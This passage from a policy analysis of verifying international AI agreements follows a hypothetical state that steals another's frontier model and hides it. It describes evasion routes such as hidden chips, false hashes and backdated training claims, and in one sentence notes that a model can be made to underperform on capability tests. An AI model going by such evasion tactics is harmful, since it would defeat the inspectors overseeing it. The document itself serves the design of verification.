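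The parties might accept every model on the first list to avoid what could be years of arguments. This would give B permission to run the stolen model, and every model that B later built on it would have a lawful parent. An announced amnesty would also encourage states to steal models before the deadline. Provisional acceptance looks better because B could list and run the model, but would lose permission for it and every model built on it if A later produced convincing evidence of the theft.

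Developers could reduce the problem now by publishing a dated hash of each checkpoint, which takes almost no effort. States could also commit to their full lists before the agreement takes effect. Harack and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which a state first commits to the information cryptographically, then reveals it in stages, with shorter delays as the agreement matures. If states committed before negotiations began, B couldn't add a model it stole during them. But a state that committed early to a stolen model would still have a dated hash for it, so the hashes of earlier checkpoints matter more than the hash of the finished file.

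### What noticing a theft is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 95 percent chance per year of catching B if it runs the stolen model on declared chips, while spies and insiders have a 10 percent chance if it uses undeclared ones. If B can get what it wants either way, it will use undeclared chips.

Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography under which cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. On declared chips, where the probability of detection is 95%, a penalty of just over 1.05 times the gain is enough. On undeclared chips, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Other states may find it hard to threaten a penalty that large, especially against a powerful country.

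If A notices the theft and its agencies' yearly chance of finding the model on undeclared chips rises to 30 percent, the penalty needed falls to about 3.3 times the gain. If that yearly chance stays constant, A has an even chance of finding the model within about 1.9 years, down from about 6.6. That is a large improvement, but B still has a 70 percent chance of getting through the first year undetected.

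A also can't count on noticing. If it notices one theft in four, the average chance of detection in the first year is 15 percent:

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%

If B doesn't know whether A has noticed, it will probably base its decision on something like this average. A could announce that it knows about the theft, which might deter B from using the model. But B might respond by moving the servers and silencing witnesses, which could lower the 30 percent again. A therefore has to choose between warning B and quietly looking for the copy.

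### Are inventories useless without theft detection?

Inventories achieve little against a stolen copy kept in storage unless the victim notices the theft. The same is partly true of older thefts, which the victim may be unable to prove without good records.

If the stolen copy is on declared chips, the inventory could alert A to the theft, whether or not B lists the model.

The claim also leaves out what a thief loses by avoiding declared chips. A state with 9 percent of the world's AI computing power, roughly China's share, would lose about 99 percent of its capacity to run the stolen model if it could use only hidden chips with 0.1 percent of the world's computing power. The remaining 1 percent might be plenty for spying or cyberattacks, but it would seriously limit the model's use in running a national economy or a huge research program.

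An inventory also makes a tip easier to act on. Harack and colleagues point out that declarations simplify the search for cheating, because inspectors only need to find a discrepancy. A technician who reports that an unlisted model is running in a basement has reported a breach, even without knowing who trained the model. Without a list, A would have to prove that the model was its own. Noticing thefts would help most where B uses hidden chips, so it complements an inventory but isn't a condition for one.

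### Investigating a mismatch

Most mismatches will probably be innocent. They can come from the usual rounding differences or from an engineer installing the wrong version of a model. Memory errors can also cause them by flipping bits, but Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 such errors per billion hours of a device's operation. A match between two parties' models can be innocent too, since both may have bought a license from the same company.

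Repeating a check helps inspectors tell accidents from cheating. Suppose harmless faults spoil one response in a million, and inspectors find a mismatch from one of B's racks. They could request another 1,000 records from that rack. They should expect 0.001 more mismatches if the first was a random fault, and about ten if A's model wrote 1 percent of the rack's responses. A software error can also cause repeated mismatches, so inspectors would still need to ask B for an explanation.

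The steps that Baker and colleagues propose for unclear tips also apply here. B could give its first explanation to a permanent commission of experts from both sides, like the one the US and the Soviet Union had for their 1972 treaty on missile defenses. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow it. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it violated the treaty. Six years is too long to wait for an honest answer under an AI agreement, so the agreement should set a deadline of days or weeks.

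If B's answer doesn't resolve the matter, the verifier can check a larger sample of work from the site or company involved. The IAEA sometimes requires a nuclear facility to remeasure its whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. For AI, inspectors could make B list and hash every model at the site. Honest companies would have a reason to keep their records in order, to avoid that expense.

Next, the verifier could use more intrusive methods. A routine test might report only a yes or a no, while a deeper one could give details of what failed. If people have to examine the records directly, B's own employees could do so first, and inspectors would read B's code only if doubts remained. B might still refuse, to protect its algorithms. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself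 a breach.

An emergency shutdown during the investigation would be expensive, and if B is innocent, it would harm B's customers needlessly. A shutdown is easier to justify for one rack than for a whole country.

Sanctions are difficult to apply when the evidence remains unclear. Suppose B has ten unexplained incidents, and each is 30 percent likely to be deliberate. If they are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that B cheated at least once, although nobody can prove that any particular incident was deliberate. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties so that a state can't carry out a large violation as a series of small, ambiguous ones. At 30 percent of the full penalty for each incident, B would receive three full penalties in total. An honest state with bad software would receive the same, so partial penalties should apply only after a proper investigation.

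### Company, customer or state?

Even a confirmed breach may not be the government's doing. Suppose an unlisted model runs in a cloud company's data center in State B, on chips rented to a customer abroad. The customer may have stolen the model and uploaded it encrypted, without the company or the government knowing. The customer may even be based in State A.

Inspectors can start with the time the model ran and the rack it ran on. Cankaya's system is meant to record enough evidence to identify each run of a model uniquely. The cloud company's rental records should then show who was using the chips, although the customer may have registered under a false name. The agreement could require cloud companies to hash every model that customers load and to block any that aren't on the permitted list. A company that skipped this check would share the blame, regardless of who stole the model.

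The government's role is harder to establish. The treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons also require states to prohibit these weapons on their own territory. An AI agreement could similarly require B to stop private companies from running unlisted models. B would then be responsible for enforcing the rule, but other states wouldn't have to treat each company's violation as an act of the government.

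B's response to the discovery is useful evidence. A government with nothing to hide should be willing to secure the file, hand over the rental records and let inspectors question the company. If it blocks access, or the records disappear while police are guarding the building, its claim that a rogue customer was responsible becomes much less convincing.

Harack and colleagues suggest another way to make governments accountable, though they designed it for algorithms. A domestic regulator would publicly approve each algorithm, so a violation discovered later would also damage the regulator's credibility. If B's regulator had certified the false training history of A's model in the same way, B would find it harder to blame the company alone. The regulator might only have been careless, but other states could reasonably demand more outside checks on its future approvals.

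### When the victim stays silent

A company that discovers a theft has reasons to hide it. The news could scare investors and customers and show other hackers that its security is weak. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology, though not from the systems where the company built its models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff and board about the breach but not the public or the FBI.

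Governments may be just as reluctant to report a theft. If the agreement requires A to protect its models, reporting a theft could mean admitting that it has broken the agreement. A might also have learned of the theft from a source inside B that it doesn't want to expose. The agreement should therefore let parties report thefts in confidence, and it should waive penalties for security failures they report promptly.

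Inspectors also can't assume that every complaint is true, because A could invent a theft to get a look at B's best model. Requiring A to have committed to its own model before accusing B would rule out some false claims, and a sealed comparison would limit what A could learn.

A late report may also arrive after B has deleted its records. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might store prompts for only a few days to protect users' privacy, while Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old evidence with better software. A reasonable compromise is to delete most records quickly but keep an encrypted random sample for several years. The verifier would choose the sample using only the records' hashes. Cost is not an obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a model.

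If A reports the theft two years later, inspectors could rerun that sample with A's weights in a sealed facility. If B had used the stolen model to write a million responses, a 0.1 percent sample would contain about 1,000 of them. The rerun could show that A's model produced these responses, while the original check could have shown only that B's declared model didn't.

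## Choosing between model checks and training checks

An agreement doesn't need every check described so far, because stopping all training, slowing research and banning the transfer of models each require different evidence. Three proposals are detailed enough to compare. State B's stolen model is a useful test of each, because a thief will look for whatever the proposal leaves unchecked.

### Plan A starts with a list

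Plan A, the deal the AI Futures Project recommends between the US and China, begins with a list of permitted models. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a story in which the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The deal's inspected data centers, which *Introducing Plan A* calls "whitesites", need monitoring equipment that doesn't exist yet and would take another one to two years to get ready.

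Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, points out that the plan would verify inference first and training afterwards. At first, inspected chips would be allowed to run only approved models with approved software. Companies would start training again in the early 2030s, under a limit on capabilities that both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would hold the limit at roughly the level of the most gifted humans and spend about ten years making AI safe.

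In the opening phase, B can't run A's model at a whitesite if the model isn't on the list. But if A has already had its model approved, and the list specifies only which models may run, an exact copy in B's data center will pass the check because its hash is approved. The list therefore also has to specify who may run each model and where. This is easy to forget when writing an agreement, though simple to include, because a rule about training doesn't depend on whose data center a listed model is in.

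B could also use hidden chips instead of whitesites. Plan A's estimate of how many chips would stay hidden is one of its less certain parts. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

### A treaty built on training limits

Researchers at MIRI took the opposite approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. At 40 percent of top speed, one server with eight H100s would reach the lower limit in about five weeks, and 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in about a month. A's model, at 10^26 operations, is 100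 times the upper limit.

The treaty restricts existing models much less than new ones. It is meant to preserve current uses of AI, even though many of today's models took more than 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

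Inspectors would first check whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. B's copy of A's model is an existing AI, so this check would raise no concern. To catch B, inspectors would also have to find out which model it is and how B got it. The treaty's overview lists export controls on AI chips and the supplies for making them under nonproliferation, but these controls would not stop a copied model file from crossing a border.

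To verify a treaty on training, inspectors also need a record of which models B had when the treaty took effect. Otherwise, B could train a model in secret after that date and pass it off as an existing one. A dated inventory, even one made only of hashes, would provide that record, so it would be useful even if the treaty did not address theft.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to verify this. The extra rule makes sense because, as algorithms improve, 10^24 operations will produce a more capable model. If, for example, the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a lawful run would match A's 10^26 model in a little over four years. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would have to keep doing so, and each cut would affect more ordinary users of AI.

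### Reporting how companies use their compute

Companies could adopt a third proposal before governments agree on anything. In November 2026, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggested that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how it would work:

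1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user and, for inference, the model.
2. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into those that help make AI more capable ("capabilities R&D") and those that don't.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.

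In one example, a company spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities R&D. To slow down, it would cut this to 20 percent and use 51 percent to serve customers.

The random choice favors large projects, so it should be fairly likely to include serious misreporting. If 10 percent of the supposedly harmless compute is really capabilities research, 30 draws have about a 96 percent chance of selecting some of it (1 − 0.9^30). At 2 percent, the chance drops to 45 percent. Someone would still have to notice that the description is misleading, so the chance of detection could be lower.

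Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand companies with strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. This estimate is for a proposed audit and depends on the added measures working against people trying to defeat them. Two of the tricks that worry them most, using compute outside the company and putting capabilities research in the wrong category, don't require an outright lie.

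A 6 percent error matters more for some rules than for others. If the error is 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capabilities R&D might be using 21 percent. That is a large overrun, but still far below the 66 percent it started from. The same error is far too large for ruling out a stolen model, as it was with compute accounting, because 6 percent of 100,000 H100s could run 375 copies of A's model.

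The logs could be more useful than the totals. Every inference entry already has a field for the model. If the company had to enter a hash of the weights there, the log would also serve as an inventory of models in use, and auditors could compare the entries with a permitted list. Auditors would still need to rerun some of the logged inference, because the company could enter a false hash. Some of the records needed for this would be missing, because Dean and Larsen's log keeps no transcript when a customer's contract says the company won't retain data.

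| Proposal | What parties declare | What inspectors or auditors check | Where B's stolen model could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, opening phase | Chips, permitted models and permitted software | Inspected sites run only what is on the list | On hidden chips or in storage; at an inspected site if the list doesn't say who may run each model |
| Draft treaty | Chips, and training runs above 10^22 operations | Where the chips are, and whether they train new models or run existing ones | Among the existing models that stay in use |
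| Compute disclosures | How a company divides its compute | The logs, the categories and whether any compute is missing | Inside the margin of error, or in the log under another model's name |

### Why a fixed list suits a pause

During a complete pause on training, nobody may add a model, so the parties can close the list of models on an agreed date. After that, checking a running model means checking whether it is on the list.

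Inspectors need to use more judgment to enforce a training rule. They have to decide how many operations a run used, whether ten small runs are parts of one large run, and whether an unfamiliar program is training anything at all. The last question can be hard to answer even when inspectors have the code. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behavior. Inspectors can avoid this problem by keeping a short list of approved programs and objecting to any program that isn't on it, whether or not they understand what it does.

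A pause is also less disruptive if data centers can keep running a list of approved models. David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off, because the technical tools aren't ready. Verification would let the data centers do useful work again, so hospitals, banks and programmers could keep the models they already use, and governments would find the treaty easier to defend at home.

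The first version wouldn't have to last, either. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that any one of several crude measures, such as very frequent memory wipes, would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to invent algorithms that get around these measures, if they could do it at all. Since the measures might take a year to install, governments would have about two years in total to build something better. The author assumes that AI doesn't greatly speed up the developers' research. That is risky in a pause of this type, because every company would still have its listed models and many chips to run them on, and could use them for that research.

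### The case against relying on inference checks alone

In December 2026, Lui warned against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, which checks that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. She sees this approach gaining favor among people who work on verifying compute. She considers training verification arguably harder, but it lets some training continue. She doesn't claim that inference-only work is useless or that everyone should switch to training verification.

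The warning is well founded, partly because pauses end. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the US and Russia let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026 after decades of such agreements. Under Plan A itself, training is expected to resume within a few years. If nobody has built good training checks by then, governments will have to extend an unpopular pause or allow training that they can't verify. Neither is a good position to negotiate from, and it would be too late to start the research.

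Companies can also keep improving their algorithms during a pause on training. Lifland describes the buildup of unused improvements as a "software overhang". When training restarts, capabilities may jump suddenly. In the meantime, someone might steal the improvements, and a stolen algorithm, unlike a model, has no weights to compare.

This objection is weaker against a strict inference-only rule than against a rule that only delays large training runs. Most research on algorithms involves thousands of small experiments, which are also training runs. If monitored chips can only run listed models, these experiments have to stop or move to hidden or exempt hardware. Researchers and their AI systems could still devise new methods and write the code for later use, so the overhang would be smaller but would not disappear.

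People who want to begin with inference can reasonably answer Lui that they don't plan to stop there. Much of the equipment also works for checking both inference and training. Under either rule, inspectors need to count the chips, record the traffic and rerun some of the work in a sealed place. Cankaya expects that checking only broad totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and inference, won't be enough. If so, an agreement about training also needs detailed records of individual jobs, and the same records can show which model ran.

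Some of the work is specific to training. Developing inference checks won't produce a reliable way to spot a forged training transcript or a test for whether a new model exceeds a capability limit. Inference checks should come first because governments could use them sooner, but the training research should start at the same time because it will take longer.

### When parties may add new models

Once training resumes, the list has to grow, and each new entry raises questions that a closed list avoided: whether the party trained the model itself, how much compute it used, whether the model is below the limit, and who decides.

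An open list helps a thief because new models can be added later. If B has stolen A's model, it can wait two years, run a sham project and present the model as its latest achievement, whereas a closed list would make B declare it on the first day, when everyone is comparing lists. Once the model is on the open list, exposing B requires training records or a comparison with A's model.

Small changes to old models also become harder to handle. Under the draft treaty, a training run below 10^22 operations needs no approval. That is enough to train a model with a trillion weights on about 1.7 billion tokens, at six operations per weight per token. If the treaty counted only the new operations, B could train its stolen copy on that much text about military planning or computer intrusion without telling anyone. During a closed-list pause, the same retraining would produce an unlisted hash and a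 clear breach. An agreement that permits new training therefore needs to count a parent model's compute in the total for any model derived from it, as a good inventory does.

The limit on capabilities that Plan A prefers avoids a problem with compute thresholds, which become weaker as algorithms improve. But inspectors then have to measure capabilities, and a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test. Inspectors would have to check whether the test results are consistent with the training records, so at this stage model checks and training checks can't replace each other.

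More reasoning time or new tools can also make a listed model more capable, as Ansari notes, without changing its hash. A pause meant to hold AI at its present level would therefore also need to list the approved software, and perhaps limit the compute used for a single task.

### How ready the inference checks are

Ansari's September 2026 paper is the broadest attempt so far to rate methods for governing AI at the inference stage. It covers twenty methods in three groups: monitoring how people use models, verifying what runs, and enforcing restrictions. Ansari rated each method's readiness on a four-level scale. The top level means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Methods at the second level need roughly two to three more years of work, and those at the third need roughly five to ten. The lowest level is for ideas that exist only on paper.

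Fifteen of the twenty methods got the best score, but the score is for their building blocks, so even these methods may not be ready for governments to use. For example, a cloud company may have working software for logging requests but no way to prove to a foreign government that the logs are complete. Ansari therefore also rated the methods against different opponents. The opponents have three levels of skill and four roles: the developer of a model, the organization that runs it, the person who uses it, and someone who retrains it or builds software around it.

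None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The good readiness scores hold only if the organization running the model cooperates and the users have low or medium skill. Restrictions built into the model also fail against someone who can fine-tune it, although a platform's controls outside the model may still work.

Nothing works well enough against State B, which owns the building, has the weights, and can fine-tune them. This is the paper's most important result for anyone planning a treaty, and a good reason not to present a product that protects a bank's data as a tool for arms control.

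Ansari rated the methods one at a time, but several independent checks catch more than any one of them alone, so the ratings don't show that a treaty can't work. If all three methods depend on the same chip, they aren't independent, because B can defeat them all by breaking it. A treaty would do better with checks that fail for different reasons, such as a network tap, a power meter and an informant among the technicians.

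The scores are also partly a matter of opinion. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second person then rated seven of the twenty. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more pessimistic. Ansari reports an agreement statistic of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect, but it falls to 0.53 if near misses get no credit. Seven items are too few for either number to mean very much. The finding about state opponents is easier to believe than the exact count of fifteen, since it agrees with what other researchers say about attested hardware in an adversary's data center.

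### What governments would have to give up

Most technical work aims to prove something about a model while revealing as little as possible. Some people consider this a distraction. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that low-tech methods are enough and that only political will is missing. Under its proposal, "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies with broad physical access. They could read staff messages, work logs, code and data on chip use.

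Inspectors with that much access would probably notice a project to train a forbidden model. They might well notice a stolen model too, since the engineers would have to discuss it somewhere. But B's navy or intelligence service could run A's model without any help from B's AI companies, so inspectors at those companies may miss it. A would also have to admit B's inspectors, and a person who reads a company's code all day learns its methods even without access to the weights. A government worried about theft may therefore be reluctant to accept these inspections.

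Plan A would make most secrets public, leaving B's inspectors fewer to steal. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a system in which everyone could see more or less anything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and anyone could run the same experiments. The resulting models would also be available to people everywhere, so B would have less need for a private copy. B might still want one because others can monitor its use of A's model through a service and cut off its access, but they can't do this if B runs a copy on its own chips.

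Companies seem unlikely to agree to this soon, as do governments, which increasingly treat AI research as a military matter. If they insist on secrecy, they will have to wait for privacy-preserving checks or accept weaker ones. For users, Ansari notes, monitoring individual requests raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training runs, because requests contain what people typed.

Definitions also cause problems. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities R&D if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the work also improves safety, and they admit that a precise definition is hard to give. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Honest auditors could classify that project differently, and governments that distrust each other will find it much harder to agree, since each will have an incentive to prefer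 the reading that suits its own companies.

A list of hashes causes fewer disputes of this kind, at least while it is closed. When someone asks to add a model, there can again be disputes, this time over who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for going into great detail on making all compute visible to governments but lacking procedures for making decisions. The draft treaty at least names a body, an executive council that begins with the US and China. The council might be unable to decide anything when its two members disagree, but this hardly matters for a closed list, which stays as it is until they agree.

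Chinese and Western researchers have found some common ground, and a group of them published a joint paper in November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn general goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials. The researchers don't speak for their governments, but they are right to start from checkable claims. Nobody can verify "B may not use dangerous models" until it is turned into a claim such as "this data center runs only these 12 files".

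Company leaders may not want a pause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. If Amodei's view prevails, the first rules will probably slow development without stopping it, and a closed list won't be enough to verify them.

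### Which rule needs which checks

One such rule is a compute cap, which limits the share of a company's compute that goes into capabilities R&D. Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

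Checking a cap on compute for capabilities R&D doesn't strictly require a list of models, so the check could miss a stolen one. Suppose B has 100,000 H100s and the cap allows it to use 15,000 of them for capabilities R&D. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, those 15,000 chips would need more than six months to perform the 10^26 operations in A's training run, not counting the experiments that came before it. If B steals the model instead, it uses none of its allowance, and its report is still accurate.

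A deployment rule restricts what companies do with models they have already trained. Lifland and a co-author (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) discuss two versions in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Under a six-month lag, a company that finishes a model in January can't use it for AI research until July. Under a freeze, it can't use any model above a set level of capability for AI research. Lifland and the co-author consider caps on AI R&D compute about as good as these rules or slightly better. They would ideally combine a cap with a lag or freeze, since the cap works immediately and the lag or freeze has longer-term benefits.

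To enforce a lag, inspectors need a dated list of models and must know which model each internal job uses. Lifland adds that they must be able to tell internal work from work for customers. Otherwise, a company might offer its new model to the public, have the public version do the research, and bring the results back in. Its researchers could also use a competitor's newer model. B could also escape the lag by stealing A's model in January and logging it as one of its own from the previous summer. A hash with a reliable date would expose this, so companies should have to commit to a model when they finish training it, not when they start using it.

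Another kind of deployment rule would let a company use a model only after making a convincing case that the model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover adds that a company can do harm without deploying anything, for example if poor security lets someone steal its algorithms. The same is true of its weights, since a rule about when A may use its own model does not stop B from obtaining them.

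Only a nontransfer rule forbids what B did. It would ban parties from giving, selling or taking models without permission. Of the four rules, it is the hardest to verify with an inventory, because it covers stored files, which no inspection can reliably find. Inspectors can only make stored copies harder to use.

Under all four rules, verifiers need to establish that declared clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses and that there are no large undeclared clusters. These are the last two of Baker and colleagues' subgoals. Lifland makes much the same point about disclosures, arguing that a cheater can break any rule on compute that nobody effectively monitors. The table therefore lists only what each rule needs beyond a count of chips.

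| Rule | List of models | Training checks | Other checks | What B could still do with A's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on all training | Essential; closed on a set date, with the permitted holder of each model | Needed to show that training has stopped; a strict check that chips run only listed models can do most of this | Reruns of sampled outputs; approved software | Run it on hidden chips, or store it until the pause ends |
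| Cap on compute for capabilities R&D | Optional, but a hash in every log entry would make theft riskier | Needed to measure and classify research, including small experiments | Audits of how companies classify their work | Run it openly and report its compute use accurately, unless someone checks the hash |
| Deployment lag or freeze | Essential; needs completion dates for a lag and capability tests for a freeze | Needed to confirm when a model was finished | Separation of internal research from work for customers | Give it a false date, or use it for purposes that the rule doesn't cover |
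| Ban on transferring models | Essential; must include stored and retired models | Needed to test each party's claim that it trained its own models | Comparison of all declared models; security around the weights; intelligence | Keep it in storage, or run it on a few hidden servers |
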